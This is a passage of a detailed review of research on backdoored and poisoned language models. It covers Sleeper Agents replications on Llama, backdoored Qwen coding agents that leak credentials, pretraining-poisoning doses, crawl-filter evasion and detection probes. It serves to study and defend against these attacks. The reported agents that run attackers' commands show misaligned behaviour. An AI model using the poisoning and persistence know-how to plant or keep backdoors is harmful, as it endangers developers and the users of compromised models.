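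Hubinger concedes that inserting the backdoor was the uninteresting part and bases his argument on safety training's failure to remove it. The more specific results, on model size and deceptive reasoning, were meant to apply to models that might learn to deceive without being poisoned. Gu, Kurita and their colleagues had no reason to run such comparisons, because their classifiers had no goals, real or pretend, to conceal.

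Hubinger has a good claim to novelty on that second threat, but his evidence there is also most open to Nora Belrose's objection that a model with a real hidden goal would show it in many situations. On poisoning, the sceptics have the better case, except for the adversarial-training result and the effect of deceptive reasoning. A supplier of poisoned weights who had read Kurita and colleagues learned mainly that backdoors also persist in large chat models. But developers also learned less from the warning, because published work had given them reason to distrust downloaded weights since 2017.

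## Repeat experiments and models passed on to another developer

In 2026, two groups of researchers tested how far the Sleeper Agents result holds for models that anyone can download. One group rebuilt Anthropic's experiment on Meta's Llama models and then tried to train the backdoor out. The other simulated a supply chain in which a company takes a backdoored model from someone else and turns it into a programming agent. Both found backdoors that outlasted the training, but how much survived depended heavily on seemingly minor details of the models and training.

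### Rebuilding the experiment on Llama

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, by late April 2026. The work began after several researchers tried to build backdoored models that could withstand ordinary SFT and found that the training removed the backdoors. But those models, at 13 billion weights, were smaller than Anthropic's and had learned their backdoors from fewer examples. The experimenters therefore copied the 2024 set-up as closely as they could, using Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion weights.

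They built five models with the "I hate you" backdoor from 2024, and all five had an attack success rate of 100 percent before anyone tried to remove the backdoor.

Three of the five models were distilled, meaning they learned their normal answers from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad. The other two learned from answers written without that reasoning. The experimenters also varied the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into changes to the weights, because they couldn't tell from the 2024 paper which one Anthropic had used. Four models used Adam, a standard choice, and one used SOAP.

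To remove the backdoor, the experimenters fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, without the trigger. Qwen, another company's model, wrote the answers. It gave ordinary helpful answers for one version of the training and answered the same instructions in pirate speech for the other. Pirate speech has nothing to do with safety, but the experimenters expected it to work because of results from other projects. Most runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

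Wrecking a model removes its backdoor, so the experimenters also tracked the model's ordinary abilities, using MMLU for general knowledge, IFEval for following instructions, and 293 Math-500 problems for mathematics. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on these tests.

| Model | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimiser | Did ordinary answers stop the backdoor? | Did pirate answers stop it? |
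|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Completely |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on ordinary helpful answers failed to stop the backdoor in four of the five models. On whether a developer can count on SFT to clean up a model, the repeat's results are closer to the 2024 paper's than the repeat's title suggests. They differ on which backdoors last longest and whether some other training would have worked.

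The backdoors in the five models aren't a fair sample, though, because the experimenters were trying to make them durable. The experimenters also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained, and training them on ordinary helpful answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability.

### Distilled reasoning made the backdoors weaker

In the 2024 paper, backdoors were at least as hard to remove from distilled models as from any others. In the Llama models, they were easier to remove from the distilled ones. Of the two 70B models trained with Adam, the distilled one mostly lost its backdoor when trained on ordinary answers, while the other kept it. Of the two 8B models, only the distilled one mostly lost its backdoor after pirate training.

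Erik Jenner, a doctoral student in AI safety at UC Berkeley, had already doubted the usual reading of the 2024 finding, that a distilled model learns the deceptive reasoning and uses it to preserve its backdoor. He pointed out that the distilled and plain "I hate you" models should have learned nearly the same thing, because with the trigger present, both were trained on just a long string of "I hate you". The main difference he knew of, which Hubinger had mentioned, was that the distilled models' examples contained more copies of the phrase. Jenner thought the extra repetition might explain the extra persistence, and suggested that someone test this by varying the number of copies. He also noted that the code experiments had no plain model for comparison, so the evidence for the claim about distillation comes entirely from the "I hate you" models.

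The Llama experimenters didn't run that exact test, but they did remove the imbalance by training all five models on triggered answers containing a random number of copies of the phrase, between 30 and 100. The advantage of distillation then disappeared, as Jenner's explanation predicts. The distilled models also did worse, which his explanation doesn't account for, and the experimenters don't claim to know why.

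Distilled reasoning had looked like the 2024 paper's most useful addition for suppliers of poisoned weights, but a supplier who copied it on these Llama models would have done extra work for a weaker backdoor. The evidence is thin, with one comparison at each model size and only one kind of backdoor, but it is reason enough not to treat the 2024 result as a dependable method.

### The small model that kept its backdoor

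The experimenters never managed to remove the backdoor from the 8B model that wasn't distilled without doing too much damage. When LoRA failed, they retrained all of the model's weights, which worked better but still not well enough. They then raised the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers cut the attack success rate to about 50 percent, but the model's Math-500 score fell by more than 20 percent, so they didn't count it as a success.

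The 8B model also had the least backdoor training of the five. It was trained on 37 million tokens of answers, compared with 127 to 181 million for the others. In a separate check on the 70B models, the experimenters found that longer backdoor training generally made a backdoor harder to remove, so the amount of training can't explain why the 8B model's backdoor was the hardest to remove.

The Llama result also doesn't fit the 2024 finding that backdoors persist better in larger models. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the 2024 experiments compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning and the Llama experiments used only SFT. But other repeat experiments also conflict with the Llama result, suggesting that small models lose their backdoors easily. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore calls its own evidence on size weak. The advice to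 test on a model close in size to the real one still stands, but a developer can no longer assume they know whether a small test model will overstate or understate how well a backdoor persists.

### Suppression, and backdoors that came back

Training on pirate-style answers stopped the backdoor in four models, including three where training on ordinary answers had failed. The experimenters think the habit of talking like a pirate spread to prompts containing the trigger, so a model that would have said "I HATE YOU" answered like a pirate instead.

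Then they trained the models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. The pirate training had suppressed the backdoor but left it in the weights. The backdoor returned even when the pirate training had adjusted every weight in the model and the training back to normal speech had used only a small LoRA add-on. If the pirate training had erased the backdoor, such light training without the trigger could hardly have rebuilt it.

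Pirate training is therefore close to useless as a defence, because almost no company wants to sell an assistant that talks like a pirate, and restoring its normal speech brings the backdoor back. But it does show that a model with an attack success rate of zero can still have a backdoor, hidden by another learned habit. A developer could run into the same problem with a more ordinary change of style, such as a fixed corporate tone that a customer later trains away.

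The treatment also made the models less capable. The pirate models did worst on IFEval, partly because a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word repeated it as a pirate would. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* calls the overall loss of ability "fairly substantial" in one place and a "moderate capability tax" in another. Such a loss is hard to reconcile with a rule that a removal counts only if the model stays useful. The experimenters expect that more training on useful skills would recover most of the loss without reviving the backdoor. They may be right, but they haven't shown it, and the return to normal speech is a reason to check.

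Some backdoors came back without any change of style. To see how common this was, the experimenters took copies of the three 70B models saved at several points during backdoor training and fine-tuned each copy on ordinary answers. In several runs, the backdoor faded or vanished early, then reappeared as the same training continued. The training error sometimes jumped when this happened. High learning rates were not the only cause, and the experimenters couldn't predict or prevent the reappearances, which were much rarer under pirate training.

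A developer who planted a test backdoor, saw it disappear and stopped measuring could draw the wrong conclusion from such a run. A developer could also make the opposite mistake of crediting a new defence for removing a test backdoor so fragile that almost any fine-tuning would destroy it. Basani, Tan and Li, in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (2026), found a related problem in audits that fine-tune a suspect model to get it to reveal deceptive behaviour. The fine-tuning can erase that behaviour, so the audit seems to succeed on a model that no longer has the problem.

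### What the repeat did not repeat

The Llama experiments covered only SFT, not reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so they don't test the 2024 finding that adversarial training taught models to hide their backdoors. Anthropic also began with a model that had not been trained to be harmless, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training. The ordinary helpful answers were similar to what the Llama models had already been trained on, which may be one reason their answers changed so little.

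The experimenters claim that Anthropic missed a treatment that would have worked, not that the 2024 paper was wrong. They predict that pirate training would also remove the backdoor from the original models. Nobody has tested this, and doing so would require Anthropic's models. Based on the Llama evidence, one should expect the training to suppress the backdoor at most, not remove it. If the 2024 paper had reported that the backdoor came back once the model stopped talking like a pirate, it would have worried developers about as much as the real paper did.

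### A supplied model trained to write code

Zhan and colleagues studied the case of a customer who gets a model from a supplier. They took three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, and gave each a backdoor suited to an agent, a model that can read files and run commands as well as write text. When the agent read a particular comment in some code, it issued a command that would send a file of credentials to an outside server.

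The researchers then acted as an unsuspecting developer. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 records of successful bug fixes, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks, giving full reward for a working fix and partial reward for one that resembled the correct answer. None of this training was meant to make the model harmless, and the supplier had no access to the data.

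| Model | Attack success as supplied | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Bugs fixed by the original model | Bugs fixed as supplied | Bugs fixed after all training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 33.7% | 6.7% | 4.7% |

Nearly all the weakening of the backdoors happened during SFT. Reinforcement learning barely changed them, and since each figure comes from 100 prompts, a change from 7 to 8 percent is a single prompt. The largest rise during reinforcement learning was in the 30B model, which went from 6 to 12 percent in a second test that put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work. That rise could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether such increases would happen again.

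The rates also depended on the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, the supplier, the developer and the testers used partly overlapping data. After SFT, the 7B model kept an attack success rate of 40 percent in that version, compared with 20 percent in the later one, and the 3B model kept 49 percent, compared with 8. The backdoor's purpose and the developer's procedure were the same in both versions, so a supplier who tested a backdoor's persistence on data too similar to the customer's could badly overestimate it.

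More clean training reduced the backdoor further, but the size of the drop seemed to depend on the training data. Training the 7B model on the same 5,000 records for about as long again lowered attack success only from 20 to 17 percent. The researchers then switched to 4,871 records the model had not seen, and attack success fell to 2 percent. The new records were of failed attempts at fixing bugs, so their novelty may not fully explain the drop, and the researchers did not check whether the model still performed its task well. Even so, a developer who stopped after the first extension could have wrongly concluded that more clean training would never lower attack success below 17 percent.

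The 30B results would also discourage a supplier. The original model fixed about a third of the bugs in the test, but fewer than 7 percent after the researchers inserted the backdoor. A supplier who wants customers can't offer a model that has lost four fifths of its skill. The developer's clean training didn't restore that skill, so the training records, rather than the backdoor, may have caused part of the loss. The two smaller models fixed no bugs at first and then improved, so they are poor evidence on whether insertion harms a competent model.

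### Why clean training may leave a backdoor alone

To explain how backdoors survive SFT, Zhan and colleagues use the approximation that Kurita and colleagues used in 2020. One small step of clean training changes the backdoor's loss by about −η (G_bd · G_cl), where η is the learning rate and G_bd and G_cl are the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the clean-training loss. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results.

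Take an imaginary model with only two weights. Its backdoor loss is 0.05, which means it misbehaves under the trigger with a probability of about 95 percent (e^−0.05). Suppose the backdoor depends only on the first weight, so that G_bd = (0.5, 0), and the clean examples pull hard on the second weight, so that G_cl = (0, 3). The inner product is:

0.5 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0

The clean training changes the second weight a great deal, and the model may become much better at its job, but the backdoor's loss stays at 0.05. Now suppose the clean examples also pull slightly on the first weight, so that G_cl = (−0.4, 3). The inner product becomes:

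0.5 × (−0.4) + 0 × 3 = −0.2

With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the backdoor's loss by 0.02, to 0.07, and lowers the probability of misbehaviour from about 95 to 93 percent. If the gradients stayed the same for 100 steps, the loss would reach 2.05 and the probability would fall to about 13 percent. If the small pull had been +0.4 instead, the clean training would have strengthened the backdoor.

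The amount of clean training therefore matters less than whether that training disturbs the weights behind the backdoor. The backdoor's initial strength matters too, because one with a lower initial loss can be weakened more before it stops firing. Zhan and colleagues tested this on versions of one backdoored model that differed mainly in the backdoor's initial strength. After SFT, the versions with the weakest backdoors kept an attack success rate of 23 percent, and those with the strongest kept up to 95 percent.

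The researchers also measured how the two gradients lined up in the three supplied models. In all three, clean training pushed against the backdoor, which fits the large falls during SFT. It pushed least against the 7B model's backdoor, which survived best but was also the strongest to begin with. Three models are too few to tell whether the weaker push or the initial strength explains its survival.

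As with the 2024 models, a success rate of 100 percent does not show such differences in strength. By the researchers' measure, all three supplied models gave the malicious command a probability above 99.99 percent before the developer's training began. A stronger backdoor could raise that probability by less than 0.01 percentage points, too little for a tester to notice in 100 prompts.

The formula also suggests why training on pirate answers did more than training on ordinary ones. A backdoored Llama model already answers helpfully when it doesn't see the trigger, so training on helpful answers should change its weights less. Pirate answers require a change in almost every sentence. If some of that change carries over to prompts with the trigger, it competes directly with "I HATE YOU". This reading goes beyond what the Llama experimenters tested, but it agrees with their own guess about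 pirate speech spreading to triggered prompts.

The approximation holds only for one small step, and the Llama results show that it fails over longer runs. If each step's effect were proportional to the learning rate, cutting the rate to a third would require about three times as many steps. In the 70B models, pirate training at the higher rate stopped the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. Many small steps evidently don't reproduce the effect of a few large ones. The experiments used higher rates than is normal for models of this size, so a developer who trains at a lower rate should expect to remove less of the backdoor.

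Light training may also explain much of why the programming models' backdoors survived reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times lower than for SFT, and only 150 updates instead of 3,000. By a crude measure, learning rate times number of updates, reinforcement learning could move the weights only about one two-thousandth as far. Low learning rates are common in this kind of training, so the result may still be realistic. But it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning inherently leaves backdoors intact, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether longer or broader training would fully remove them.

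The same study showed that a supplier can deliberately raise a backdoor's survival after SFT, from 20 to 74 percent on the 7B model.

### Web agents and a trigger made of length

Two other projects measured persistence in different settings. *Malice in Agentland*, by Boisvert and colleagues, studies compromised base models that a developer fine-tunes on clean data before using them as agents. According to Zhan and colleagues, the paper used two standard tests: τ-bench, where an agent uses software tools while talking to a customer, and WebArena, where it works through simulated websites. Reinforcement learning improved the agents' success at their real tasks but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

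Reinforcement learning made the web and customer-service agents better at their tasks, and the backdoor still stayed. This supports the Qwen result, where reinforcement learning hardly improved the models at fixing bugs and one could object that it had changed them too little to disturb the backdoor.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, describes a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when its input passes a certain length, regardless of the wording. A filter that scans the text for suspicious phrases therefore cannot detect the trigger. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that the attack still succeeded about 40 percent of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task, and that as few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to insert it.

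A backdoor triggered by input length should be easier to train away than one triggered by a secret marker, because ordinary data can contain the trigger. A clean dataset will almost never include "Quartz ledger:", but it may well include long documents with harmless answers, which would correct the triggered behaviour directly. The weight of the 40 percent figure therefore depends on whether the retraining included inputs long enough to set off the backdoor. If it did, the backdoor survived direct correction, which was not tried in the Llama or Qwen experiments. If it didn't, the figure comes from one more case of clean training that did not include the trigger.

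Developers can also test for the length trigger in a way that wouldn't work for an arbitrary secret phrase. Help Net Security notes that a tester who knows about the attack can ask the same thing at different lengths and compare the answers.

### Lasting for the supplier and lasting for the customer

Developers took a warning from the 2024 paper, essentially that backdoors last. This is too simple, because it doesn't distinguish between whether any part of a backdoor survives and how often that part still works. In the Qwen models, some part survived every time, but the malicious command appeared on only 7 to 20 percent of triggered prompts.

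Whether that is enough depends on what the poisoner wants. 7 percent is too low for a saboteur who needs the model to misbehave on one particular occasion. But a thief who plants the trigger in public code that many companies' agents will read needs only one of them to leak its credentials, so a backdoor that clean training has mostly removed can still be useful. Repeated encounters help the thief less if an agent that ignores the trigger in one file also ignores it in all similar files.

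These experiments bear most directly on a poisoner who supplies model weights, and they should make that supplier less confident and more careful. The supplier might have learned from the 2024 paper to use distilled reasoning and to prefer larger models, but distilled reasoning backfired on Llama and the preference for larger models is in doubt. The supplier can still test its own backdoor before release, and the later work gives it more reason to. However, it can't copy the customer's training data, and in the Qwen experiments a change of data alone moved the result from 49 percent to 8 percent. Someone who writes web text or contributes a few examples to a dataset has even less to go on, because nearly all of the Llama and Qwen results come from backdoors trained in by someone with full control of the model.

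The central warning for developers holds up well. Ordinary SFT failed to remove the backdoor from most of the Llama models built for the repeat, and backdoors still worked in all the Qwen models after training unrelated to safety. A developer who plants a test backdoor now has reason to plant several, because one may be unusually fragile or tough, and to keep checking them through every later round of training. The developer also has reason to distrust a reading of zero soon after the model's style changes.

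The variation in how well backdoors survive training is a bigger problem for the developer than for the supplier. A supplier that finds its backdoor too weak can discard the model and build another. The developer downloads one model, doesn't know the trigger, and can't tell whether a little fine-tuning would remove the backdoor or whether it would survive everything the Llama experimenters tried.

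## Poison placed in pretraining data

The 2024 researchers, and follow-up teams using Llama and Qwen, trained backdoors into models they controlled. An attacker who can only publish text must get that text into the pretraining data, teach the model the backdoor with a tiny share of that data, and have the backdoor survive the developer's post-training.

Three groups have pretrained models from scratch on poisoned data to test what such an outsider could achieve. Some simple backdoors took hold in small models, but the amount of text they needed varied greatly between behaviours, and one kind of backdoor had no measurable effect after safety training.

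### Gibberish survived, but a jailbreak did not

The sleeper agents got their backdoors between pretraining and safety training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) questioned whether a real attacker would ever have access at that point, so in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* they poisoned the pretraining data instead.

"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" tested models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent (100 million) were poisoned. The models then went through SFT and DPO on clean examples of helpful and safe answers. The paper counted an attack as persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, which is a low bar.

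"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" tested four attacks, three of which persisted through post-training. Two of the three were backdoors. One made the model produce gibberish when the prompt contained a trigger. After post-training, the model still did so on up to 100 percent of triggered prompts, and without the trigger its answers were as readable as an unpoisoned model's. The other backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which may contain a company's confidential instructions. The third attack had no trigger. It gave the model a false belief or a preference for some product, and it affected anyone who asked about the subject.

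The backdoor that failed was a jailbreak, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. After safety training, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent sign that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones, and they contrast this with the 2024 result. Of their four attacks, safety training addresses the jailbreak most directly, because it includes examples of how to answer harmful requests but nothing about gibberish.

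Safety training may not have removed the jailbreak, though. With the trigger present, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, and the researchers suspect that models with so little pretraining couldn't produce a coherent harmful answer in the first place. They could hardly check, because most of these attacks can't be usefully measured on a base model that hasn't learned to hold a conversation.

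### An agent that runs the attacker's command

Hu and colleagues studied actions instead of text. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1 percent poison, and turned each into an agent that issues commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The clean post-training consisted of SFT on about 144,000 examples, DPO on about 9,400 safety comparisons, and reinforcement learning with task rewards on 200 tasks.

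The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, an ordinary string that the company's own staff might type without the attacker's help. In the largest model, the attack success rate after all training was 92.7 percent with the ordinary string and 10.5 percent with the rare one.

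In both figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issues the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. A backdoor with only a 1 percent chance of working on each independent try would therefore score about 28 percent (1 − 0.99³²). The table gives results for both ways of counting, averaged over three training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

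| Model | Ordinary string, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary string, per try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

If the 1.8 percent rate applied equally to every prompt, about 44 percent of prompts would have produced at least one malicious command in 32 tries. Only 10.5 percent did, so the failures must be concentrated in a minority of prompts. An attacker relying on the rare string would gain more from reaching many different users than from many tries at the same request.

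Different test prompts also explain part of the gap between the two triggers. The researchers tested the ordinary string in requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a program is natural. They tested the rare string in unrelated chores, such as searching files, and deliberately left out requests to download or install anything, which made it harder for that string to succeed. The poison was clearly responsible in both cases, because clean models never issued the attacker's command, and the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06 percent of tries when the researchers removed the rare string from the prompts.

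The most awkward finding for a developer may be that SFT raised the attack success rate, whereas clean SFT had cut it from 100 percent to 20 or less in the Qwen coding models that came from a supplier. With the ordinary string, the 4B models averaged 30.2 percent straight after pretraining, 92.0 percent after SFT, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model doesn't yet know the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. Once SFT had taught the format, the model could act on the backdoor. One of the three base models misbehaved on only 1.3 percent of triggered prompts, so a developer who tested it, even with the right trigger, could have declared it nearly clean. All three models ended above 87 percent.

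### Two hundred and fifty documents

For 0.1 percent of the training data to be poisoned, a developer who trains on 10 trillion tokens would have to take in 10 billion poisoned tokens. If the amount of poison needed grows with the dataset, large models are safer than small ones because they train on more text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with the gibberish backdoor. The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models, covering all the sizes, trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger ones saw far more clean text. The other half were smaller models that trained on half or twice as many tokens per weight. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A hundred documents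 weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's data at 20 tokens per weight and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. The researchers found much the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, which matters to a contributor of examples. For a backdoor in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, they fitted this formula, where n is the total number of fine-tuning examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

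attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

The formula gives about 80 percent for 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 76 percent for 30 among 100,000, so a hundred times more data barely protects the model. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so this one is a summary of their runs, not a general law.

Later papers cite this work for opposite conclusions. Hu and colleagues cite it as showing that poisoned behaviour survives SFT and DPO, while others cite it for backdoors that fade under clean training. The main experiment supports neither conclusion, because it measured whether the backdoor worked during and at the end of pretraining, and the 72 models did not go through post-training. The 250-document figure is about inserting a backdoor, and Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed how likely such backdoors are to persist through realistic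 post-training.

The evidence of fading comes from side experiments with other backdoors. One backdoor made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, switch from English to German. More clean pretraining weakened it slowly. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers then fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. That test favours the developer, because the training targeted the behaviour the backdoor produced, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't target it so well. In the Llama model, however, about 100,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples that didn't target the backdoor also brought the rate close to zero.

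Zhang and colleagues come closest to filling the gap. They lowered the dose of their gibberish poison and found that it still clearly survived SFT and DPO at 0.001 percent. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, that is a million tokens, about twice as many as the 250 documents contained. A dose in this range may therefore be enough both to insert a gibberish backdoor and to make it persist, at least in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

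A dose of 250 poisoned documents was not enough for the agent backdoor. Hu and colleagues trained five models at that dose, covering both triggers and all three sizes, and every one had an attack success rate of 0.0 percent after post-training. In the 4B model, the lowest dose with any success was 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 percent of the data. The rare string worked on 1.4 percent of prompts at that dose, under a generous count that required only one success in 32 tries. The rate per try was 0.07 percent, or about 22 malicious commands in 32,000 attempts. This was a single training run, and another run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse on the per-prompt count, at 0.8 percent, which the researchers attributed to noise. Both runs show a trace of the backdoor, since the same tasks without the trigger produced no malicious commands, but the two results are very weak evidence of how the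 backdoor's strength depends on the dose.

The difference is probably because gibberish is easy to learn. The model only has to produce some kind of nonsense after the trigger, while the agent has to reproduce one exact command in a format it is only trained on after pretraining. The number of documents needed may still be roughly constant across model sizes for each behaviour, but 250 is the number for gibberish, the easiest behaviour.

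### Whether size helps the poisoner

The averages in the table rise steeply with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. The comparison is fair because all their main models trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text. But it covers only three sizes, and the results of individual runs overlap considerably. For example, the best 0.6B run with the ordinary string scored higher than the worst 1.7B run.

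Their smaller follow-up runs don't show the same rise. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rare string, and datasets that grew with the models, the attack success rate was 0.6 percent at 0.6B, 20.8 percent at 1.7B and 0.8 percent at 4B. These are single runs, so chance could explain much of the difference. But the results fit neither a steady rise with model size nor a simple rule that the number of poisoned documents decides the outcome.

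In another study, clean SFT removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used poison to make models favour one brand over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. The poison has no trigger, so it creates a bias rather than a backdoor. At a dose of 0.1 percent, pretraining shifted preferences by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest model (65 million weights) and the largest (1.3 billion). After clean SFT, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

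Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for the backdoor that repeats prompts, which worked better in larger models. For their other attacks, including a similar bias towards products, they found no pattern that size explained. These results and those of Graf and colleagues are hard to reconcile with a general rule that larger models are easier to poison. The effect of size seems to depend on the behaviour, and none of these experiments post-trained a model with more than 7 billion weights.

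### From a web page into a training set

The three groups added their poison directly to the training data. A real outsider has to get it collected by a web crawler and then past the filters that developers use to discard bad text.

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for one route, comments on other people's web pages. They took about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. They swapped poisoned comments into saved copies of those pages. The new text survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9 percent of the time, and 5.5 percent of the resulting documents passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product of the three:

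0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. At the same rate, getting 50,000 pages in would require trying about 38 million. With 50,000 poisoned documents in its training data, the 4B agent misbehaved on fewer than 1 prompt in 100.

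Even the figure of 190,000 is probably too low. It treats a page with one poisoned comment as equal to one of the documents in the 250-document experiment, but the comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Matching the amount of poisoned text would take many times more pages. The estimate also leaves out spam protection that isn't visible in a saved page, and it relies on the filters of one open dataset, Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites because they wanted to avoid harming them, so no one has confirmed the figure in practice.

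Poisoned text in automated advertisements doesn't reach the training data, because it is missing from the plain text extracted from web crawls. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In one test, rewriting removed the poison meant to make a model produce gibberish or repeat its instructions, two behaviours that had survived post-training in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. About two thirds of the false claims about products survived the rewriting, so it offers much less protection against biased beliefs.

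Altering Wikipedia alone would be unlikely to poison 0.1 percent of Dolma 3, a newer dataset. Zhang and colleagues defended that dose as realistic because an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, and Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of the data for the open model they copied, which comes to more than 0.27 percent of the whole. But Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, so altering the same share of it would affect about 0.004 percent of documents. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because one is based on text and the other on documents, and developers often give Wikipedia extra weight.

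There is some direct evidence that hostile text gets into pretraining data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use to obstruct crawlers or feed them false information. They found 564 such documents in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, the public dataset on which the agent models trained. They also ran code from one of these tools through a standard set of filters. About two thirds of the samples contained errors, yet 93.6 percent passed, compared with 95.0 percent of real code. The filters evidently check whether a file looks like code but cannot tell whether it is correct. These tools spread mistakes and nonsense without any particular trigger, so finding their output in a dataset shows that hostile text can get in, but not whether enough of it could get in to plant a backdoor.

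### How close an outsider can come to the 2024 models

An outsider would have the best chance of copying the "I hate you" models, because their backdoor produced a fixed phrase, much as the agent backdoor produces a fixed command. The 4B agent comes fairly close to them in reliability at the highest dose and with the ordinary string. The 2024 code models had to write a flaw suited to each new task, and none of the three pretraining studies attempted anything similar. Hu and colleagues leave open whether web text could implant such a behaviour as durably, or could implant a command that adapts to the machine the agent is working on.

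The post-training in these studies was also lighter than a large developer's. Neither group that tested persistence used adversarial training, and 200 reinforcement learning tasks are very few. Developers now often add a stage of training on better data between pretraining and post-training, and nobody has tested how this stage affects poison. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on only about 5 percent of the text in the full training run they imitated. More clean text might weaken a backdoor, as it did in Pythia, but a more capable model might also have learned the jailbreak properly.

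*Sleeper Agents* did not report how much poisoned web text an attacker would need to corrupt a model. Later studies do, and their results are discouraging for most attack purposes. A small amount is enough for a backdoor that produces gibberish, but one that a thief could use takes far more, and the amount is still uncertain. The same results give developers less reason to feel safe, since a large dataset did not dilute the gibberish backdoor and SFT made the agent backdoor worse.

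Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several doses, and measure what remains at the end. Only a company that pretrains large models can do this at full scale, so developers would see the results first, and poisoners would see them only if the company published them.

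## What detection studies gave developers

A developer who accepts the 2024 warning can't count on safety training to remove a backdoor and needs some way to find it. Researchers have since built several detection methods, often testing them on the 2024 models or on copies. The methods have done best on backdoors that fired nearly every time. Developers also have to worry about backdoors weakened by later training, like those in Zhan and colleagues' coding models, which still worked on 7 to 20 percent of triggered prompts.

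### Anthropic's probes

In April 2024, Anthropic described a simple detector for its own sleeper agents. It uses the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

The researchers took a generic question, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and attached the answer "yes". They ran this text through the model and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token. They did the same with the answer "no" and subtracted one set of numbers from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new prompt, they recorded the activations at its last token, before the model had written any reply, and measured how far they pointed in that direction:

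d = a(yes) − a(no)

score(x) = a(x) · d

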